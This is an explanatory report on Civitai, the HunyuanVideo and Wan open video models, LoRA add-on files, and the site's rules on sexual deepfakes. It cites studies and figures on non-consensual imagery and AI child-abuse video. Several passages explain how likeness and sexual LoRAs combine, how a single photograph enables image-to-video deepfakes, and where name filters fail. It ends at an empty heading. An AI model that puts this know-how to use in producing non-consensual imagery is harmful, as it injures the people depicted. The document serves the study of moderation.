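# Civitai and open video-generation models: deepfake risks and content rules

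## Civitai, open video models and LoRA files

Civitai is a website where people publish AI models that generate images and video, and can pay to run them on the company's servers. In late 2024 and early 2025, the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba released video models that anyone could download and modify. Civitai's users published small add-on files for them, called LoRAs, some of which helped the models depict real people and others sexual acts. Civitai's rules allowed both kinds of file but banned sexual depictions of real people. The dispute is over whether a site can distribute both and still control what people make with them.

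### A file library and a paid service

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started Civitai in 2022 for people sharing work made with Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator from Stability AI. The journalist Sharon Goldman reports in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* (2023) that his "passion project" grew from four people to fifteen. Chartable's podcast listing *Building an AI creator community w/ Civitai founders* names Maxfield Hulker as his co-founder.

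In November 2023 Civitai announced a $5.1 million seed round led by Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm. The news outlet 404 Media, which had already investigated sexual deepfakes on the site, criticized the deal in its headline, *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*. Civitai then had about three million registered members and 10 million visitors a month, and planned to expand from images to video, according to the trade outlet Voicebot in *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023). *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) also gives three million members, but for November 2024. That number is probably a year old, because the 7,000 sign-ups a day that Voicebot reported would have added about 2.5 million members in a year. *Perpetuating misogyny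 with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) uses a dataset of more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from the site.

Civitai runs a model library and an on-site generation service. In the library, users upload model files with a description, tags and example images, and other users download the files and run them on their own computers. Civitai can delete a file from its pages, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and it doesn't see what they make with them on their own computers. On-site generation uses servers that Civitai runs or rents, so the company can refuse a request or inspect a result. Civitai told Goldman that this service opened in September 2023 and that users were making three million images a day with it by that December. Users pay in Buzz, the site's own currency, which covered video as well as images by the time 404 Media published *Civitai,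 Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card Processor*.

Buzz also pays for "bounties", in which one user posts a request and offers a reward to whoever fulfils it best. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for LoRAs, the add-on files at the centre of the video dispute, and about 30% for finished images, so most requests were for a reusable tool. The researchers classed 69% of video requests as adult, the highest share among the main types, compared with 49% of image requests. The sample of video requests is small, since everything other than LoRAs, images and full models made up about 5% of bounties, and nearly all the video requests predate good open video models.

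Maier did not deny that sexual material was on the site. He argued to Goldman that the people who made it had improved the models for everybody, above all in anatomy, and that the "bad actors" were a small share of users. Civitai said less than 20% of posted content was rated PG-13 or above. 404 Media had reported that 60% of a set of 50,000 images was adult content. Civitai dismissed that figure, saying the data came from June 2023, when its generator was still in internal testing. The two figures use different thresholds and periods, and neither counts pictures of real people separately, which would be more useful.

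### HunyuanVideo and Wan

Until late 2024 the best video generators were closed. Customers typed requests into the developer's website, and the developer could block a request, filter the result or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour). Once the model is on a user's machine, the developer no longer controls what it makes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) notes that filters often do little there.

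Tencent released HunyuanVideo in December 2024. With over 13 billion parameters, it was then the largest open video model. In a comparison using more than 1,500 prompts and 60 human evaluators, it scored higher than the closed models Runway Gen-3 and Luma 1.6. *HunyuanVideo* (Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2024) presents the release as an attempt to do for video what open models had done for still images, which was to let outsiders develop many new methods. It attributes the slower progress in video to the lack of a strong open base model.

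HunyuanVideo is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise in a compressed version of the clip, with a quarter as many frames and an eighth of the height and width, and removes the noise in stages, guided by an encoded version of the user's text. A decoder then expands the result into ordinary frames. Its highest training resolution was 720 by 1,280 pixels over 129 frames, a little more than five seconds at 24 frames per second. The model treats a still image as a one-frame video, and Tencent trained it on images and video together. Photographs, which exist of nearly everyone, can therefore be used to train a video model on a person's likeness.

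Size was the obstacle for home users. Thirteen billion parameters at two bytes each take up 26 gigabytes on their own, and the best consumer graphics cards of 2024 had 24. Alibaba's Wan 2.1, released in February 2025, reduced this problem. It came in versions with 14 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, and the smaller one needs only 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Wan*, even the large version can run on about 13 gigabytes if the software keeps most of the model in ordinary memory and moves pieces to the graphics card as needed, though this makes it slower.

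Alibaba published the source code and all the models in the Wan series. The Wan Team's *Wan* (2025) covers text-to-video, which makes a clip from a written description alone, and image-to-video, which starts from a supplied picture. The team reports that it used an internal safety model to score all its training data for sexual and other unsuitable content, then filtered the data on those scores. Such filtering limits what a base model can depict when people first download it, but does not stop them from adding the missing material afterwards.

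Alibaba kept adding to the Wan family. Hugging Face lists a Wan 2.1 model that generates the motion between a first and last frame, and another, VACE, that can use a face or an object as a reference. Wan 2.2 added 14-billion-parameter models for text-to-video and image-to-video, a 5-billion-parameter model that handles both, and Wan-Animate, which either transfers the movements and expressions in a video to a person in a picture or replaces the person in the video with the one in the picture. Several of these models need only one image of a person and no specially trained file, so a rule about files that reproduce real people does not cover everything the later models can do.

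### How a LoRA changes a model

A video model is in large part a stack of matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which the computer multiplies its data again and again. To teach the model a new face by ordinary retraining, one would adjust all of those numbers and save a full copy of the result. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a far cheaper method while adapting language models at Microsoft. Their name for it, low-rank adaptation, gives the files their name. They leave the original matrix alone and train a correction to be added to it:

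W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is the original matrix and W is the new one. B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their product is a correction the same size as W₀. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and the fraction α/r scales the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the correction changes nothing at first. Training then adjusts A and B and leaves W₀ frozen. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for one task is much simpler than the model itself, and in their tests LoRA matched or beat full retraining on several language models.

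*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the combined size of the two thin matrices as r × (inputs + outputs) numbers, where r is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. HunyuanVideo has an internal width of 3,072. For a square matrix of that size, a rank-16 correction has 98,304 numbers, about 1% of the matrix's 9.4 million.

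LoRA files are therefore small. In the largest example Hu and colleagues give, the saved version of an adapted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fell from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up 35 terabytes as full copies, but only 354 gigabytes as one shared base model and a hundred LoRAs. A site like Civitai can thus hold many thousands of variations on a few base models, and a user who already has the base model can try a new variation after a short download.

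Training a LoRA also takes little computing power, because the computer has to keep running records only for the numbers it is adjusting, and a LoRA has few of them. For still images, Hawkins and colleagues found makers who reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person, and a tutorial advertised as producing a finished file in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. That time is the tutorial's own claim and is probably the fast end of the range, but a hobbyist could still do the work if it took several hours on a gaming computer.

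The third property, easy combination, causes the most trouble for moderators. A LoRA adds corrections to a base model, so software can apply two at once, one for a face and one for a movement or visual style, even if different people made them independently. The results vary because the corrections can interfere with each other. A moderator who examines the files separately may see a portrait model with innocuous examples and a sexual model that depicts nobody in particular, and each can be within the rules.

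A LoRA generally works only with the base model it was trained on. The still-image LoRAs that Civitai had accumulated since 2022 could not be used directly with HunyuanVideo, and HunyuanVideo LoRAs did not work with Wan. Users who wanted a particular face or act in video had to train a new LoRA for the model they were using.

### The rule that video inherited

When HunyuanVideo appeared, Civitai let users publish likeness models, meaning LoRAs or other models made to reproduce a particular real person. It also allowed models for mature content, its term for sexual or otherwise adult material. But users could not depict real people sexually. Hawkins and colleagues quote the policy: "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context is strictly prohibited." A separate rule barred all photorealistic depictions of minors. Anyone who found a model of themselves on the site could ask Civitai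 to remove it.

The policy also mentioned everyone's right to their own likeness, but Civitai did not require uploaders to show consent. In practice, the prohibition applied to what was visible on the site, mainly the example images beside each file. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole, because a likeness model with clean example images complied regardless of what people later made with it. They write in their abstract that the deepfake models violate the hosting platforms' terms of service, but conclude in their detailed reading that such models on Civitai violated the intent of the terms and not the wording. The detailed reading is more reliable because it follows the text of the policy.

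Civitai had already gone further with bounties. In August 2024 it prohibited bounties for depictions of real people, so by December users could upload likeness models but could not openly commission them. Enforcement was inconsistent, and Ghosh and colleagues found that prohibited requests persisted after the change. Civitai also placed a notice on requests involving a real person, restricting them to non-sexual images and non-commercial use. In the researchers' collection, this notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones, which it was meant to prevent. The sample of sexual requests is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Civitai continued to allow likeness models of real people until May 2025, when it banned them across the site, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

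### What had already happened with still images

The study by Hawkins and colleagues is the best measure of what the original rule permitted. They collected the public records of every model that uploaders had labelled as depicting a celebrity, and found 34,439 on Civitai, with a total of 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Other writers cite these figures as "almost 35,000" deepfake model variants and "almost 15 million" downloads. Four in five of the models were LoRAs. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded them, half had shared a single model, and one had shared 975. Uploaders used the "celebrity" label loosely, and at least one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

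The study's other well-known figure, that 96% of the models target women, comes from a different sample. The researchers hand-labelled 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and the model-hosting site Hugging Face, all built on the Stable Diffusion or Flux families of image generators, and judged gender from the name of the person depicted. They found that 2,008 of the models depicted women. A separate check of the hundred most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai showed a similar imbalance, with 97 depicting women and one depicting a man.

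It is much less certain how many of the models were used for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. About one in seven of the celebrity models had a suggestive tag, and well under 1% had an explicit one. The tags probably understate the intent, by an unknown amount, because uploaders had good reason not to mention sexual uses that the site forbade. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and download counts don't show what people did with the files. The count also leaves out models that people trained and kept private.

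The uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image model than its predecessors. By December, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs that the researchers examined on Civitai were of identifiable people. Other things may have contributed to the jump, but makers of likeness models took up the better base model within months, at a time when the rules allowed them to publish the results. The same may happen with video models, though the study covers only image models and its data stop in December 2024, the month Tencent released HunyuanVideo.

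## What users uploaded for HunyuanVideo and Wan

Likeness models for video appeared on Civitai within weeks of HunyuanVideo's release. On 7 January 2025, the journalist Martin Anderson searched the site for "Hunyuan" and got 128 results, of which 22 depicted celebrities and 18 were for hardcore pornography. The celebrity share, 17%, is well below the 44% that Hawkins and colleagues found among new Flux LoRAs, but they counted all identifiable people and Anderson counted only celebrities, which may explain part of the gap. The maker of one likeness file trained it on only 16 images.

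### From upload to private use

To make a LoRA, a user collects pictures or clips of whatever it should add, then trains it at home, on a rented machine or through Civitai. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Civitai's own count that users trained 446,000 LoRAs with the site in 2024, presumably nearly all for still images. If the maker publishes the file, other users can post their own clips on its page, where Civitai can inspect them. When someone downloads the file and runs it at home, Civitai records only the download.

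The original rule could therefore apply to the file, its page and the clips that users posted, but not to private use. A user could load a permitted likeness file and a permitted sexual file together, and the prohibited combination existed only on that person's computer. Anderson's 22 celebrity files and 18 pornographic ones make 396 possible pairs. Not all of these pairs would have worked well, but a moderator searching the library would have found none of them.

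When a likeness file is paired with a file that teaches a sexual movement, the likeness file is probably easier to replace. If Civitai removes it, a user with 16 pictures and a suitable graphics card can train another. A user who wanted one of a classmate or a former partner would probably have had to train it anyway, because the public files were mostly of famous people. Training a movement file requires video clips, and the finished file works with any face.

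People without the skill or equipment could offer a bounty for someone else to do the work. Ghosh and colleagues identified 323 bounties for deepfakes of real people, sexual or not, of which 289 targeted women. Actors were by far the largest group. Sexual bounties of all kinds paid $6.00 on average. Few of these requests were for video, but the researchers' point that a finished LoRA file can circulate long after the requester has what they wanted also applies to video.

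### How this differs from face-swapping

Older deepfake videos were mostly face-swaps, in which software replaced the performer's face in each frame of an existing video. The performer's body, hair and movements stayed the same, as did the rest of the picture, so the maker had to find a video of someone whose build roughly matched the target's. The new face tended to flicker or slip when the head turned or a hand passed in front of it. Good results usually required hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target.

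Unlike a face-swap, a video model with a likeness LoRA doesn't need an existing video. It generates the whole person and the surroundings. The face also stays steadier from one frame to the next, because the model works on all the frames of a clip together. The people depicted lose one way of proving that a clip is fake, since an investigator can sometimes expose a face-swap by finding the original video, and a generated clip has no original. In early 2025, the method was limited to clips of a few seconds. It was also limited by the training images, because a LoRA trained on 16 portraits contains almost no information about the person's body, so the model invents one.

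The same properties are useful in filmmaking. A visual-effects artist can put a lead actor's face on a stunt performer, make an actor look younger, or keep an invented character's appearance consistent between shots. Fictional characters were the second most common theme in the bounties, at 30%. People also train models on themselves.

An uploaded file contains no evidence of consent. Ghosh and colleagues found four requests in which the poster claimed that the subject was themselves or their spouse, but nobody on the site could check these claims. One poster made the claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request.

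### Wan's first day

Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in February 2025. Hobbyists who make AI pornography began using it within about 24 hours and soon shared dozens of short videos, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. On Civitai, the reporter found two Wan files for making pornography, published a few hours apart. Each already had hundreds of downloads, and its page showed dozens of pornographic clips.

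The maker of one of the two files offered it for both Wan and HunyuanVideo. LoRAs don't transfer between the two models, so the maker presumably trained it twice on the same material. This helps explain the speed, since a maker who has already gathered and labelled clips for one base model can reuse them as soon as a better one comes out, and the remaining work is mostly computer time.

HunyuanVideo was already popular on a Telegram channel for sharing non-consensual AI pornography when a user there welcomed Wan as better at complicated motion. This is good evidence that people who make such pornography wanted Wan, but weaker evidence of what they had made with it by then, because 404 Media did not identify real people in the clips it counted on Civitai.

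### Sexual use across ten model families

Kamachee and colleagues made the first broad comparison in November 2025. They chose ten families of open-weight video models, each with a model downloaded more than 10,000 times in a month from Hugging Face. They looked through more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where they could count how often each family appeared. Most offered no usable count, so they chose six Reddit forums (three general, three sexual), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models to evade Civitai's moderation.

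The researchers searched Reddit for each model family's name and recorded the number of results. For model files on Civitai and the archive, they searched with the sexual-content filter off and then on, and counted the difference as sexual content. For videos on Civitai, they counted sexual results by searching for three explicit words, and counted the rest by searching with the filter on.

They then calculated two shares for each family: its percentage of all the sexual hits for the ten families, and its percentage of all the other hits. Dividing the sexual share by the other share gives a ratio. Above 1, the family turns up more often in sexual material than its general popularity would predict. The paper names four families as disproportionately used for sexual content:

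| Model family | Reddit: sexual / other (ratio) | Model files on Civitai and archive: sexual / other (ratio) | Videos on Civitai: sexual / other (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.08% / 15.79% (2.54) | 61.96% / 41.20% (1.50) | 94.08% / 90.62% (1.04) |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.04% / 8.66% (0.70) | 15.85% / 23.67% (0.67) | 4.89% / 3.29% (1.48) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.51% / 23.95% (1.90) | 7.81% / 8.80% (0.89) | not available |
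| LTX-Video | 0.45% / 10.88% (0.04) | 5.85% / 2.51% (2.33) | 1.01% / 6.05% (0.17) |

Among the Civitai videos from these model families, Wan accounted for 94.1% of the sexual videos and 90.6% of the others, while HunyuanVideo accounted for 4.9% and 3.3%. A larger share of HunyuanVideo's videos were sexual, but Wan was used for about 19 times as many sexual videos. A policy aimed at the total amount of sexual video would therefore start with Wan.

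Wan's ratio of 1.04 also could not have been much higher. Wan had 90.62% of the non-sexual hits, so its ratio would reach only 1.10 even if it accounted for every sexual video on the site. On Reddit, where Wan had 15.79% of the general hits, the ratio could rise much further, and it reached 2.54. None of these ratios measures the proportion of a model's output that is sexual. Wan's ratio could be 1.04 whether a small minority of its videos were sexual or most of them were.

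Of the four families that the paper singles out, the case is strongest for Wan, the only one with ratios above 1 on all three measures. HunyuanVideo's ratio is above 1 only for Civitai videos, and LTX-Video's ratios range from 0.04 to 2.33, which looks more like noise or a peculiarity of one site than a consistent pattern. The search counts are also crude, because a search for a word as short as "Wan" on a general AI art forum may well return posts about Obi-Wan Kenobi. In a separate comparison with xAI's closed generator Grok Imagine, the paper gives Wan's Reddit ratio as 1.39 instead of 2.54. Both figures are above 1, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

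A larger limitation is that the study counts sexual content rather than NCII, which the researchers did not look for, for legal and ethical reasons. They assumed that models popular for sexual content would also be popular for NCII. That assumption is reasonable for a rough ranking of models, but it is weakest on Civitai. The site's rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave anyone making them good reason to do so elsewhere, so a sexual video on Civitai may well show a person who doesn't exist.

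The researchers collected their data about six months after Civitai's May 2025 ban on likeness models, so the counts can't show how many likeness files for HunyuanVideo or Wan the site had hosted before then. The archive may preserve some of those files, but the published figures combine the archive with Civitai. Anderson's count of 128 results, though small, remains the more direct evidence for the period when the original rule was in force.

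### What the developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues also checked what the developers of the ten families had published about five measures against sexual misuse: removing sexual material from the training data, changing the trained model so that it suppresses sexual output or resists retraining, testing what the model could produce, releasing it in stages, and mentioning NCII in the license.

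For Wan, the researchers found one sentence on filtering the training data and nothing under the other four headings. Alibaba did not reply when they asked for details. For HunyuanVideo, they found only a bullet point in the license that prohibits NCII. Tencent described its data filtering at some length in *HunyuanVideo*, but those filters select for visual quality and motion and remove watermarks, borders and logos. None of the ten developers reported a staged release or any safeguard built into the model after training. Five mentioned NCII in their licenses, which are hard to enforce against someone working at home.

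The researchers read only English-language reports, and developers may have done more than they reported. The researchers contacted all ten developers, but only the CogVideoX team replied. It said it had filtered its data and tested for sexual output, but didn't specify how.

There is some evidence that filtering adult content out of training data reduces the number of sexual models users upload. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on images filtered this way. Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 sexual models on Civitai for that generation, against 37,075 for the unfiltered first generation. But most of that drop came from people avoiding the model altogether. The ratio of sexual to other models fell from 0.49 to 0.20, which implies roughly 930 non-sexual models for the second generation and 75,000 for the first. Some users said they had left because it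 couldn't make sexual images, and others complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists.

A filtered model can also be retrained, which is what a sexual LoRA does. Researchers are working on models that resist retraining, and Kamachee and colleagues cite a method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual material. A safeguard that a determined LoRA maker can defeat may still stop casual users, unless the maker publishes the LoRA as a small file that anyone can download.

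### AI videos of child sexual abuse

The steepest recorded increase comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its analysts identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The widely repeated increase of 26,362% comes from a slightly earlier count of 3,440 in IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), and is so large mainly because the starting number was 13. The 2025 total is more informative, at about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos that the analysts assessed that year. They placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of the others.

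Part of the increase seems to have been a move from still images to video. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 AI images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together and 8,029 for 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. Still images fell to 4,512 in 2025, according to Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The total for both formats rose by about 15% while the number of videos multiplied. IWF's analysts had noticed the same shift in their daily work. But IWF (2026) found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

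IWF does not attribute these videos to Civitai. It says that the spread of open video models in 2025 "may also have contributed" to the rise, and that the count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Open-weight models were also not the only means of making such videos. IWF describes websites that need a single picture of a child and no technical skill. For non-consensual sexual video in general, 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* reports wide use of several other generators that lacked basic safeguards, including Pixverse.

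## Making video on Civitai's own service

Running HunyuanVideo or Wan at home takes a good graphics card and some patience with software. For users who have neither, Civitai sells video generation on its site. It launched this service in late 2024. Civitai's *Two Years of Community-Driven Innovation* (2024) still listed video generation as a plan on 11 November of that year. A few weeks later, Haiper, a London company with a commercial video model, said in a press release that its model was the first on the site.

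Haiper's model was closed, but the service later added open ones. According to Civitai's developer documentation, by 2026 it offered models from the HunyuanVideo, Wan and LTX families alongside commercial ones such as Google's Veo 3, xAI's Grok, Kling and Vidu.

On-site generation is also Civitai's main source of income. Civitai reported $1.7 million from it in 2024, about 80% of revenue, though nearly all of that must have come from still images. The company's listed costs that year totaled about $5.3 million, against revenue of $2.1 million, so it can't easily afford to lose paying customers because of a filter.

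### From request to clip

A user opens the generator, chooses video, picks a model and supplies a prompt, a picture or both. Some models accept more than one picture. Civitai's *Vidu Q1 Reference to Video (R2V) Launch + New Pricing* describes a mode that combines up to seven pictures of characters, scenes and props, and an optional prompt. The user pays in Buzz, the job joins a queue, and a server returns a temporary link to the finished clip.

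Civitai runs HunyuanVideo on its own pool of machines. Its 2026 documentation page, *HunyuanVideo generation*, gives a typical wait of 5 to 30 minutes. Users can attach LoRAs from the library to change the subject, style or motion, and set how strongly each one applies. They can also replace the base model with any modified version of HunyuanVideo that Civitai hosts. Someone without a graphics card can therefore use much of what other people have uploaded, as long as Civitai allows those files on the service.

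Civitai's *WAN video generation* lists five versions of Wan, from 2.1 to 2.7. fal, an outside company that runs AI models for other businesses, offers all five and is the only provider for the three newest. Civitai's own machines can also run 2.2 and, as a legacy option, 2.1. The overview marks only version 2.2 as supporting LoRAs. Versions 2.6 and 2.7 can instead take a subject or a movement from a reference video, and 2.7 can also edit a video the user supplies. So on the newer versions, a real person's likeness is more likely to come from the user's own pictures and clips than from a LoRA in Civitai's library.

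### What a clip costs

A HunyuanVideo clip costs more the higher its resolution, the longer it runs and the more steps the model takes to remove noise. Five seconds at 854 × 480 pixels and 40 steps costs roughly 500 to 1,000 Buzz. That is about 50 cents to a dollar at the exchange rate given by AI Tools Atlas, a third-party directory, of about 1,000 Buzz to the dollar.

The directory's rate fits Civitai's pricing formula, though it isn't Civitai's own figure. For Wan 2.2 on Civitai's machines, the formula appears to start from 420 Buzz per hour of computing. At the directory's rate that is 42 cents, a plausible hourly rent for a high-end gaming card. Civitai then multiplies this by eight. For HunyuanVideo it multiplies the estimated computing cost by five, so the computing for the example clip would cost between 10 and 20 cents.

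| Five-second clip | Price in Buzz | Approximate price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo, 854 × 480, 40 steps | 500–1,000 | $0.50–$1.00 |
| Wan 2.2, 720p, fast mode | 130 | $0.13 |
| Wan 2.2 with a LoRA, 720p | 475 | $0.48 |
| Wan 2.6, 720p | 650 | $0.65 |
| Wan 2.6, 1080p | 975 | $0.98 |

Civitai also lets users train new video LoRAs for a fee. The default price is 3,000 Buzz, about three dollars, according to Civitai's *Wan video LoRA training*, and users can train on images, video clips or both. A third of the price pays for the training itself, and the rest pays for saving versions and making preview videos along the way. A full run usually takes 20 to 60 minutes. In 2026 Civitai still labelled the feature a preview and warned that it might not run on every group of machines.

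Three dollars is half the $6.00 average payment that Ghosh and colleagues found for sexual bounties. The comparison is loose because those bounties were mostly older and mostly for still images. But a person who had the pictures would no longer need to pay a stranger or tell them who the subject was.

### Where Civitai can check a job

Every on-site job passes through Civitai's systems, so the company has several chances to refuse it. When fal runs the model, fal can also refuse the job.

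Checking the prompt takes the least computing power, because software can read it before video generation starts. A filter can look for a person's name next to a sexual term, but this fails if the identity comes from a LoRA or a picture and the prompt names nobody.

Civitai can see which LoRAs a user combines in an on-site job, which it cannot see from the library alone. If a request pairs a LoRA of a real person with a sexual one, the service can refuse it. Until Civitai banned likeness models in May 2025, on-site generation was the best place to enforce its rule against sexual depictions of real people, because the company could check the combination before the video was made. Civitai's documentation also includes a way to look up whether a given user may generate with a given file, so the service will not necessarily run every file in the library.

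Software can check a supplied picture for nudity, a face that appears on a list, or signs that the person is a child. It can run similar checks on frames of the finished clip. Checking the clip can catch sexual content regardless of what produced it, but only after the server has already generated the video. The software also cannot tell from the frames whether an adult agreed to appear in them.

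Hany Farid, a specialist in synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had good filters on both prompts and output, and that output filtering was by then fairly standard. But OpenAI could simply block nudity, whereas Civitai permits sexual content and has to distinguish clips of real people from clips of invented people, which can look the same.

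The 2026 documentation describes some of these checks. A safety check is on by default for Wan jobs, and Civitai's *Video generation* includes a setting for whether a job may produce mature content. Civitai's *ACE-Step music generation* says that a music job can fail as "blocked" after moderation of its description, lyrics or cover picture. The same system handles video jobs, so it probably moderates their text and pictures similarly. Users can pay with one type of Buzz, Blue Buzz, only for non-mature content.

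Most moderation on the service has to be automatic. Civitai counted 599.6 million images and videos made on the site in 2024, an average of 1.6 million a day. It had 22 staff, about 40% of whom worked on moderation, community relations and content creation. Users published 39.9 million images that year, including some made elsewhere, so more than 90% of what the service generated never reached a public page where another user could report it.

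All of these checks apply only to jobs run on Civitai's service. If Civitai refuses a HunyuanVideo job, a user with a suitable computer can still run it at home using downloaded files, including any LoRA trained on the site. Users can't do this with closed models such as Veo 3 and Kling.

Server checks are still worth having. With them in place, someone without the equipment can't just spend about a dollar to make a prohibited video, but has to buy a graphics card, or at least rent a machine and learn to use it. That probably deters many casual users but few committed ones.

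### The OctoML precedent

Civitai had already had a dispute over server-side filtering in December 2023. The company OctoML was then generating Civitai's images on rented Amazon machines. 404 Media obtained internal messages in which OctoML staff worried that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML responded by filtering everything it generated for Civitai, and a simple request for a nude picture then produced an error message. A Civitai community manager complained that the filter was very conservative and would probably block harmless images.

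OctoML then ended the contract, as PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) also reported. Civitai asked its users to complain to OctoML and looked for a provider more sympathetic to open models. By that Saturday it had a candidate, and it told users that sexual generation might return the next day. The filter had immediately applied to every user, but it lasted only as long as Civitai and OctoML worked together.

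Civitai introduced two measures of its own that week. One automatically added a small file, meant to steer the model away from depicting children, to any job whose prompt had a mature theme. Civitai launched it on 5 December, and the file's page showed that it had been applied to more than 1.4 million images by that evening. Civitai told Goldman that users were making about three million images a day that month, so either a large share of jobs were sexual or the trigger was very broad.

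The other measure blocked prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. When 404 Media tested it, the filter stopped requests for some very famous women, but the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities.

### One photograph is enough

Image-to-video makes that weakness much worse. Moderators can search for a likeness LoRA by its title, its example images and often a name in its tags. An image-to-video job may contain a photograph but no name and no likeness model, so a name filter and a ban on likeness models can miss it even when both work perfectly.

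This also puts people with few pictures online at greater risk. A likeness LoRA needs about 20 pictures, which are easy to collect for an actress and harder for a colleague who seldom posts. 404 Media reported that a single image had become enough for a short sexual video, and almost everyone has at least one photograph online or on someone else's phone. It also reported that people made most such videos with mainstream tools from well-funded companies.

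Civitai could compare uploaded faces with a collection of celebrity photographs. No such collection exists for private people, and to build one, a company would need to store the faces of a large part of the population. A private person is also unlikely to notice a deepfake of themselves and ask for its removal, since the clip may never appear on a public page.

Under a broader rule, the service could refuse to make sexual video from any picture that seems to be a photograph of a real person, so it would not need to identify the person. But Civitai's users have spent years making generated people look like photographs. Software would sometimes mistake an invented character for a real person and block a permitted job, and sometimes make the opposite mistake. The rule would also stop adults from making sexual video from pictures of themselves. That restriction seems reasonable, because the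 site has no reliable way to tell them from someone using a stranger's picture.

In November 2026, Civitai made it easier to start from an image by adding a button that opens the generator with the first frame of an existing video loaded, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). The button works on any video on the site, which is safer than an upload from a user's phone insofar as Civitai has already had a chance to moderate the video. But if moderators missed a clip of a real person, anyone who sees it can use it to start another video.

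### The "configuration issue"

In May 2025, 404 Media found that Civitai's video generator was producing sexual videos of real people. Civitai's rules had prohibited such videos from the start, and this time the company could not blame users running models on their own computers, because the videos came from its own paid service. Civitai attributed the failure to a "configuration issue" and changed the generator. The fix reportedly stopped videos of celebrities but not videos of other people.

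A configuration error is a believable explanation for the celebrity videos. Civitai had been filtering celebrity names in its image generator since 2023, and someone may have failed to apply a similar check to video, or applied it wrongly. Civitai could correct such an error quickly. But the error doesn't explain why the generator went on making videos of people who weren't famous. The more likely reason is that the repaired check depended on recognizing well-known people, so it had nothing to compare the others with.

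## How the likeness and mature-content rules were applied to video

Civitai tightened its content rules in April and May 2025, and payment companies had a large part in both changes. The new rules covered video, though Civitai did not write them specifically for it, because video LoRAs are model files like any other and posted clips depict people and acts just as pictures do.

### The payment dispute

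*Civitai Green Gets an Upgrade* (Civitai, 2025) dates the dispute to January 2025, when payment processors told the company to remove all mature content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai kept mature content but tried to satisfy the processors by removing some types of it. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, fetishes involving bodily excretions, guns pointed at people, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

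The banned themes applied to content in general, so they covered video LoRAs and posted clips. It is less clear how well Civitai enforced them in its video generator. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's account of its moderation work that year, describes a system introduced in March that checks generated images against written policies. Staff could test a new policy on hundreds of images before using it, and within hours they added the categories that the payment processors wanted. But the account mentions only images, and in May the video generator was still making sexual clips of real people.

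Likeness models, including any for HunyuanVideo and Wan, stayed on the site after the April measures on real people. The models were less prominent and earned their makers no money, but anyone who found one could still download it.

Despite the concessions, Civitai announced on 19 May that card payments would stop on 23 May, after which users could not buy Buzz or start memberships. The halt did not change the content rules. It affected on-site generation more than the library, and probably video most, since a clip costs far more Buzz than a picture. Civitai turned to gift cards and experimented with cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

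### The ban on real people

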